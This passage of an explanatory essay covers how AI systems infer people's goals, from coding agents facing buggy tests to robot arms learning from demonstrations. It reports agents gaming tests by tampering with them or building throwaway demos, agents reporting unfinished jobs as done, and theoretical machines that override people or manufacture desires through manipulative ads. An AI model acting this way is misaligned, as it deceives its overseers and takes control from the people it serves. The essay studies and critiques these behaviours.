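Some training methods try to teach agents to recover from errors without teaching them to make the errors. In *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026), a model summarises an agent's failed runs as a list of traps, such as menus that don't exist. The agent makes the first few moves of a task unaided, then continues with the list's help. It is trained to imitate only the successful continuation, with the unaided moves as context. On a test of desktop tasks, the success rate rose from just over 30% to more than 50%. In *Trajectory2Gym*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) similarly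 keep an agent's rejected commands and the resulting error messages visible during training, but train it to imitate only what it did next. Codex, by contrast, learned to predict both mistakes and corrections. These experiments didn't test either method on coding agents, though the idea would transfer easily.

### Tests that describe the bug

A test runs the code on a known input and checks the output. A test that average([2, 4, 6]) equals 4 is more exact evidence of the programmer's goal than the function's name. But someone could also write a test by running the faulty function and recording its answer, 6, and that test would match the function's actual behaviour rather than the expected behaviour.

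In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) examined which of these guides language models. They showed four models Java code and a test, and asked whether the test's expected result was correct. In some cases they had put a bug in the code but left a correct test unchanged. When given the most information about the code, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60.3% of correct tests when the code was right and 46.6% when it was buggy. The acceptance rate fell from 55.2% to 39.0% for DeepSeek V3, and from 80.6% to 72.0% for Codestral, a model specialised for code.

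Names helped the models work out what the code should do. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced descriptive names in the tests with labels such as "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. Renaming didn't change what the code did, so the drop came from the names alone. Some of it may have occurred because the renamed tests looked unusual, rather than because they held less information about the programmer's intention.

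These models are old, but the same weakness appeared in a newer experiment with a more realistic setting. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) put small faults into 145 real updates to three widely used Python projects. They kept only faults that a test could detect but the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty updates, given the old code, the faulty new code and a list of the changes, but not the correct version. The table shows the results.

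| Result of the test | SciPy (%) | Qiskit (%) | pandas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code and fails on the correct code | 16.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Fails on the faulty code and passes on the correct code | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Passes on both | 64.6 | 69.5 | 41.4 |
| Fails on both | 15.9 | 19.7 | 37.0 |

The tests in the first row make the fault harder to remove, because anyone who fixes it will see a test fail. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error, and the model wrote a test requiring that error.

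The procedure made this more likely. The model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, so the researchers had built in the assumption that the programmer makes no mistakes. Ordinary test-writing tools do the same and throw away tests that still fail, so they would have discarded every test in the second row, the only ones that revealed a fault.

Charoosaei and colleagues found that 83% to 91% of the tests that expected faulty behavior still did so at the end of the project history they studied. An assistant that later relies on those tests to infer what the programmer wants will get the goal wrong and may undo a correct repair.

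One remedy is to write tests from a description of the goal rather than from the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), a pilot study of 10 real bugs, five models wrote tests without seeing the program, and their tests agreed more with the stated requirement than with the program's behavior. However, the researchers based each requirement on the developers' fix, so the models had a more exact statement of the goal than most users would give. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that a written specification helped models detect faults, but not enough to make their tests reliable without human checking.

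*ExecCritic* (2026) makes the inference more explicit. Its test-writing agent must list the evidence for the behaviour it expects, the plausible interpretations it rejected and the details it deliberately left unchecked. Similarly, an observer of a failed attempt has to consider several goals before settling on one.

### When tests, code and request disagree

Even a test that a person wrote can be wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) deliberately alters the tests in existing programming tasks so that they conflict with the task descriptions. If the description implies that f(2) should be 4, the altered test might require 5. In another version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5. An agent can pass only by departing from the description or tampering with the tests, so a pass is a sign that it put passing the tests ahead of doing what was asked.

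*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a program that looks for such conflicts before the agent starts. One model reads the task description and the existing code, then writes a precise account of the intended behaviour in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. It does not see the tests, because a wrong test could distort the account used to check it. Another model translates the tests into Lean without correcting them, and the program checks whether the two agree. The check can show that they conflict, but not which one the person would endorse.

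When code fails a test, whether the code or the test should change depends on the project's history. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a request to remove some old behaviour that an existing test still required. The agent recognised that it could either update the test or redesign its code to preserve the old behaviour. Updating the test was correct, because the request was newer and specifically about that behaviour. If a change had broken the same test by accident, the code would have needed repair instead.

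*TestSuiteBench* (2026) uses a program known to be correct to sort such disagreements by cause. The test may be based on a misreading of the specification, the specification may contradict the program, or the specification may not cover the case. Someone repairing ordinary software has no such program, and if the specification doesn't cover the case, reading it more carefully won't resolve the disagreement.

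A test can also match the request but leave out most of it. In *Building to the Test* (2026), people asked agents for a software library, which is code meant for other programs to use. Agents that could run the tests passed them by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, leaving the library unused or missing. Agents without the tests built too little of the library. Tests are evidence of what someone wants, like the drops beside the prong, and an agent that aims only to pass them is treating that evidence as the goal.

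### When to ask the programmer

If the evidence conflicts, an assistant can ask the programmer, and it should do so when guessing would do more harm, on average, than interrupting. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that the function called "average" should return an average. A wrong repair would waste an hour of the programmer's time, and a question would take two minutes. Guessing would waste six minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If it were 99% sure, guessing would waste an average of 36 seconds, so it should go ahead with the repair.

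The assistant may be able to work out what the programmer intended without asking. If another part of the program prints the result next to the words "mean score", the assistant doesn't need to interrupt anyone. If the programmer has left the assistant to work overnight, waiting for an answer could delay the job for hours, so it may be better to make a repair that is easy to undo and mention it in the final message.

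This depends on assistants pointing out conflicts. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested 14 combinations of models and coding software, including in scenarios where the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction. OpenAI's Codex coding agent and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in all six of their replies. The surrounding software mattered too, since Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in only three of six replies when it ran in Google's coding tool.

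In other scenarios, which involved half-finished jobs or disagreements between tests and code, agents rarely took a shortcut and reported the job as done. Most combinations never did it in 12 runs, and the worst two did it twice. Three runs per scenario are enough to show large differences between systems but not small ones. The figures also measure only whether an agent mentions a problem, not whether it asks a useful question about it. An agent that says "The documentation disagrees with you" has mentioned the problem but left the programmer to work out what to do. It would be more useful to ask "Should this return the mean or the variance?", because that names the two possible goals and the programmer can answer in one word.

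Johnson and Soloway had already concluded that some programs were too ambiguous to interpret without talking to the student, and suggested sending those students to a human teacher. The Center for the Study of Evaluation's *Intelligent Computer Assisted Instruction (ICAI)* (1986) evaluated PROUST in use and found few significant effects on what students learned, although most liked using it. It recommended that PROUST check with students whether it had guessed their plans correctly. Today's assistants should also check their guesses, since they can infer too much as well as too little. *Wink* (2026) lists drifting from the user's request as one of the three main problems in coding sessions that users disliked.

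## When an AI system infers a goal the person did not have

A coding assistant can ask whether a function should return the mean or the variance, but the question helps only if the programmer wants one of the two. Programs that infer goals usually choose from a list that somebody wrote in advance, and a person may want something that isn't on it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), using a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee to a table. The robot could represent three things that people might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. Some of the people guiding the arm cared about something else, such as not getting coffee on their clothes.

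### The best goal on a bad list

Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with one another, so one goal can get a high posterior probability even if all of them fit the behavior badly. Suppose a robot's model includes two goals with equal priors, and a person's movement has a probability of 0.001 under the first goal and 0.0001 under the second. The posterior for the first goal is 0.001 / 0.0011, or 91%. It would be the same if the likelihoods were 0.5 and 0.05.

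A low likelihood doesn't prove that the list of goals is wrong, because a person can move an arm in so many ways that any exact path is improbable. It helps to compare the movement's probability under each goal with its probability if the person were moving at random. If the person chose at random from 100 possible movements, the probability of this one would be 0.01, which is ten times its probability under the better goal.

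The robot can include this comparison by considering two possibilities for each goal, one in which the goal explains the movement and one in which the movement is random. If all four combinations have equal priors, the first goal's posterior is (0.001 + 0.01) / 0.0211, or 52%, barely above its prior of 50%, and the probability that the movement is random is 95%. With likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.03, the first goal's posterior would be 89%, and the probability of a random movement would be 6%.

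### A robot that estimates its own confidence

Bobu and colleagues' robot makes a finer version of this comparison. It gives each path x a cost, C, which is a weighted sum of its three features. The weights, θ, represent how much the person cares about each one. The probability of a path follows the Boltzmann policy, applied to whole paths instead of single steps:

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β × C(x, θ)) / [sum of exp(−β × C(x′, θ)) over the alternative paths x′]

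Programmers usually fix β, which sets how consistently the person chooses low-cost paths. This robot infers it along with the weights:

P(θ, β | x) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

When β is 0, all paths are equally likely whatever the weights, so the robot learns nothing about the goal. When β is high, only paths close to the best one are likely. A path that looks good under some set of weights therefore raises the robot's estimate of β, and a path that looks poor under every set lowers it. Bobu and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence that it understands the person.

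The robot considered 19 sets of weights, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 alternative paths. Twelve people guided its arm by hand from a cupboard shelf to the table. In the well-specified condition, they had to keep the cup away from the laptop, and the robot had a feature for this. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When it combined all 12, the right goal was still the most probable. But two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop, so the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the best demonstrations.

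In the misspecified condition, people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. It gave all the sets of weights almost equal probability and put most of the probability for β on the lowest values. Combining the 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence further.

Bobu and colleagues also had people correct the robot by pushing its arm as it worked. The robot compares each push with the gentlest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount. The two are similar when someone who wants the cup lower pushes it straight down. Someone straightening a tilted cup may also lower it a little, but their push is an inefficient way to do that. The robot then has low confidence that the person meant to change the height, and hardly changes its weights.

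In a study of these corrections, 12 people did four tasks. Estimating β made no significant difference in the two tasks where the robot had a feature for what people were correcting. In the other two, where it lacked such a feature, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour than one with a fixed β. Estimating β could keep the robot from learning a false goal, but the robot still could not learn the true one this way. Participants reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but they did not rate it significantly higher for understanding or completing the task.

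### Confident in the wrong goal

The robot can also be confident and wrong. Bobu and colleagues repeated the task of keeping the cup away from the body, but with a different starting position. Some people's paths now happened to avoid the laptop too, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were avoiding it on purpose. This error would do little harm if nothing moved, but could matter once someone moved the laptop. The robot had low confidence when other people carried the cup past the laptop, so varied demonstrations can expose this kind of error.

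The robot also had difficulty with a goal that was on its list. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point, so its ideal path went straight down and then along the tabletop, and people's natural movements looked like poor attempts. The robot could be unsure after one demonstration, but it identified the right goal from all 12 together.

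A longer list would not remove the problem, because with enough goals, the robot could find one to fit almost any single movement. Low confidence may also mean either that the person wants something that isn't on the list or that the Boltzmann policy is a bad description of how that person acts, and Bobu and colleagues' method can't distinguish the two.

### Why more observation does not settle it

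The impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann shows that this ambiguity isn't specific to one robot. They suppose that an observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. There is nothing left to learn by watching, and the observer only has to separate the behaviour into a reward function and a planner. Three absurd answers always fit:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour regardless.
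- The person wants to do exactly what they do. Each action they take has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the highest reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the lowest reward.

The second answer is the one reached by an observer who rules out error: anyone who spills coffee must have wanted to spill it.

Preferring the simplest answer doesn't rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function, and argue as follows:

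1. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the person's behaviour, and this takes very little code. No answer can therefore be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
2. Each absurd answer is a description of the behaviour plus a few lines, so it is about as short as an answer can be.
3. A sensible answer probably needs more. For example, it would have to record how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.
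4. Any sensible answer also has an opposite of about the same length, which reverses both the reward function and the planner.

The third step is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible answer. The proofs of the other steps assume a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could invent a language that made the sensible answer the shortest, but only if they already knew which answer was sensible. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

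Inferring the wrong goal can be harmful. Whatever a machine decides to do, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes that decision at least half as bad as the worst possible decision.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Goal inference is still possible despite this result, because programmers can supply the missing assumptions, as they do when they tell an inverse planning program what kinds of mistakes players make. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple assumptions of this kind will be enough for observers to work out the rest from data.

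*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes what can happen when a program makes wrong assumptions about a person's biases. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work. But a program that assumes people overvalue immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

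Shah and colleagues wanted a program to learn people's biases from data, and considered three assumptions that might make this possible:

- The person plans in the same way in similar tasks.
- The person's choices are close to the best ones.
- The observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

The first assumption isn't enough by itself, because someone who always maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who always minimises its opposite. Adding either of the other assumptions lets the program reject the opposite reward. Shah and colleagues show that the impossibility result then no longer obviously rules out finding the right answer, but they don't prove that the program will find it.

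Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people moving around a grid. Some underestimated the risk of slipping into a dangerous area, while others planned only a few steps ahead. A neural network learned to imitate how they planned, and the program then searched for rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behavior. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They therefore recommend a compromise between learning from data and using what psychologists already know about human biases.

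The third assumption seems realistic for a household robot, since people could tell it what they want in a few tasks. The first is more doubtful, because people may have different habits and shortcuts for different tasks.

Knowing how someone reached a decision may also help to identify their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker with Bob and decides to call rather than fold. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same decision. If Alice were a computer program, someone could check whether it had used the cards or Bob's behaviour, as long as its variables meant what their names suggested. If Alice were human, they would first have to work out what each part of her brain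 activity represented.

### What the person was able to show

Another useful assumption concerns what a person could have done instead. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, use "choice set" for all the demonstrations that someone is able to give. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may want to keep a cup upright but lack the control to do it. The robot has an estimate of the choice set, S, and judges a demonstration d only against the alternatives in that set:

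P(d | r, S) = exp(β × r(d)) / [sum of exp(β × r(d′)) over every demonstration d′ in S]

Here r(d) is the reward for demonstration d. Suppose a user spills 75% of the coffee, and the robot considers two equally likely goals, keeping the coffee in the cup and pouring it out. For the first goal, the reward is minus the fraction spilled. For the second, it is the fraction spilled. With β at 5, the robot's conclusion depends on what it thinks the user could have done:

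| Amounts the robot thinks the user could have spilled | Probability that the user wanted to keep the coffee in |
|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 0.08 |
| 75% or 100% | 0.78 |
| 75% only | 0.50 |

The robot will rarely know the true choice set, so Jonnavittula and Losey compare overestimating it with underestimating it. In their proof, they assume that people always give the best demonstration they can. A goal then has a likelihood of 1 if the demonstration is the best in S for that goal, and 0 otherwise.

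If the robot overestimates the person's ability, the demonstrations it thinks the person could give may include one that serves the true goal better but that the person couldn't give. The robot then assigns the true goal a probability of 0 and can become certain of a wrong one. If the robot underestimates the person's ability, it can never rule out the true goal, because the best demonstration in a large set is also the best in any smaller set that contains it. At worst, the robot thinks the person could only have given the demonstration it saw. Every goal then fits equally well and the robot learns nothing, which is better than being certain of a wrong goal.

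The robot can't wait for people to show it their whole choice set, because they are trying to give good demonstrations. With two possible demonstrations and β at 5, the chance of seeing the worse one at least once in 50 tries can be as low as 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead creates alternatives by changing the demonstration it has seen. It adds small random errors, leaves out some of the joystick commands or makes the commands change less often. The resulting movements should be ones the person could have made with less care or effort.

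Ten students tested Jonnavittula and Losey's method with a joystick and a robot arm. In one of three tasks, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. In another, the researchers added random movements while users tried to stack a marker. The method estimated the intended goal more accurately than either a method that assumed people could give any demonstration or one that considered only random errors. Users also rated it significantly higher. However, in all three tasks something prevented people from showing what they wanted, so it was always right to assume limited ability.

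### Assuming too much error

Suppose a user with full control of the arm wants to pour the coffee out but stops after spilling 75% of it. A robot that considers only spills of 75% and 100% would still give a probability of 0.78 to the goal of keeping the coffee in, and might turn the cup upright. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes a perfect demonstrator, who would have emptied the cup.

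Mistaken corrections can be common even if a robot is fairly good at recognising accidents. For example, people might tip a cup 1,000 times, 950 on purpose and 50 by accident. A robot that notices 80% of the accidents and mistakes 10% of the deliberate tips for accidents would intervene 135 times. In 95 of those cases, or about 70%, it would override someone who meant to tip the cup.

A robot that assumed every tip was deliberate would never override what a person meant to do, but it would leave all 50 accidents uncorrected. Assuming that people meant what they did protects them from needless correction, but it also makes an observer more likely to miss a failed attempt or blame someone for an accident.

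A machine that models people as irrational may have an incentive to take control from them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that can leave a person alone or override their behaviour, and that scores the results with the person's own reward function. Unless the person already acts perfectly, the machine can score higher by making them act as a perfect planner would. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't include self-determination, so the score doesn't count the loss of control as a harm.

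An AI system may even create the goal that it then infers. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. If the system assigns even a small probability to the new desire being the person's own, giving people desires that are easy to satisfy may raise its own estimate of how well it is doing.

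### Assistants that speak when nobody needs help

Some recent tests, like MindHelper, measure whether assistants can hold back as well as whether they help. In *Omni-Life*, Hong, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 versions of AI assistants that process video and sound as events happen. Their benchmark has 400 videos. The assistant should speak at least once in 290 of them and stay silent throughout the other 110. Some pairs of videos are almost the same, except that a hazard remains in one and somebody deals with it in the other.

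The table compares four of the assistants with the average for four people. The second column covers all 555 moments when someone needed help, and the last column counts a video as correct only if the assistant did everything right and said nothing unnecessary.

| | Gave the right help on time (%) | Stayed silent when no help was needed (%) | Handled the whole video correctly when help was needed (%) |
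|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.34 | 91.82 | 53.10 |
| MOSS-VL | 5.77 | 82.73 | 4.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.42 | 93.64 | 3.79 |
| Gander | 1.08 | 99.09 | 2.07 |
| JoyAI | 20.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

JoyAI helped most often but spoke during every video that required silence. Gander almost never interrupted, but it missed nearly every chance to help. MOSS-VL had the best overall result, at just 4.48%. Gemini chose the right content in 78.25% of multiple-choice questions about the videos, so its poor result seems to come partly from not recognising when to speak.

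Reminding Gemini of its task every five seconds raised its rate of correct, timely help from 3.42% to 20.54%. But its unwanted responses also rose, from 0.57 to 5.16 per minute that it should have been silent.

Hong and colleagues compare *Omni-Life* with eight earlier tests, none of which includes videos in which the assistant should stay silent throughout, though one of them, EgoSocial (2025), tests whether an assistant should intervene in a social situation. In *Omni-Life*, each assistant receives a written description of its task, so the results measure how well it holds back when it knows what to watch for. An assistant that had to infer the person's goal could also err by inferring the wrong one.

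### Autonomy and surveillance

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to help people achieve what they value, without taking failure as proof that someone never wanted to succeed. But they warn that even assistants designed to help can reduce people's autonomy, and say such systems should have the willing consent of the people they help.

They are more concerned about surveillance and manipulation. Their method was far from ready for such uses in 2020, but they thought it highly likely that governments, militaries and the security industry would adopt mature versions of similar technology. Even if a program that looks for "suspicious intent" seems harmless by itself, they ask researchers to consider who would use it and how, especially where the police already target marginalised groups more heavily.

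A program that allows for human error can recognise a failed plan, but it can also mistake harmless behaviour for a failed attempt at a crime. The person can't clear themselves by pointing out that nothing happened, because a failed attempt would also explain that. If very few of the people it watches are planning a crime, most of those it flags may be innocent, for the same reason that most of the robot's corrections to tipped cups were mistaken.

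### Asking, offering and undoing

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when a robot working with someone has low confidence in every goal on its list, it should stop and ask. A robot doing a task near someone could instead ignore a push it can't explain and carry on. This keeps it from learning a false goal, but stopping would be safer when the push might be a warning, such as when someone pushes the arm away from their face.

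A robot that asks only when its confidence is low would not have asked here, because it was confident that people cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues therefore call for research into how robots can tell people what they have learned. If the robot had said that it was keeping the cup away from the laptop, the person could have explained that they were worried about their clothes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe assistants that offer help when someone seems to be following a poor plan. An offer lets the person decide, though it can still interrupt them. The assistant could offer a specific action, such as holding the cup upright, so that the person knows what they are agreeing to.

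If the assistant acts without asking, it should choose an action the person can easily undo. A person can move a cup back, but can't put spilled coffee back in it. If the person moves the cup back, the assistant has new evidence that it inferred the wrong goal, but it can use this evidence only if it accepts that the person may have acted on purpose. An assistant that expects people to make mistakes too often may treat the move as another mistake and move the cup again.
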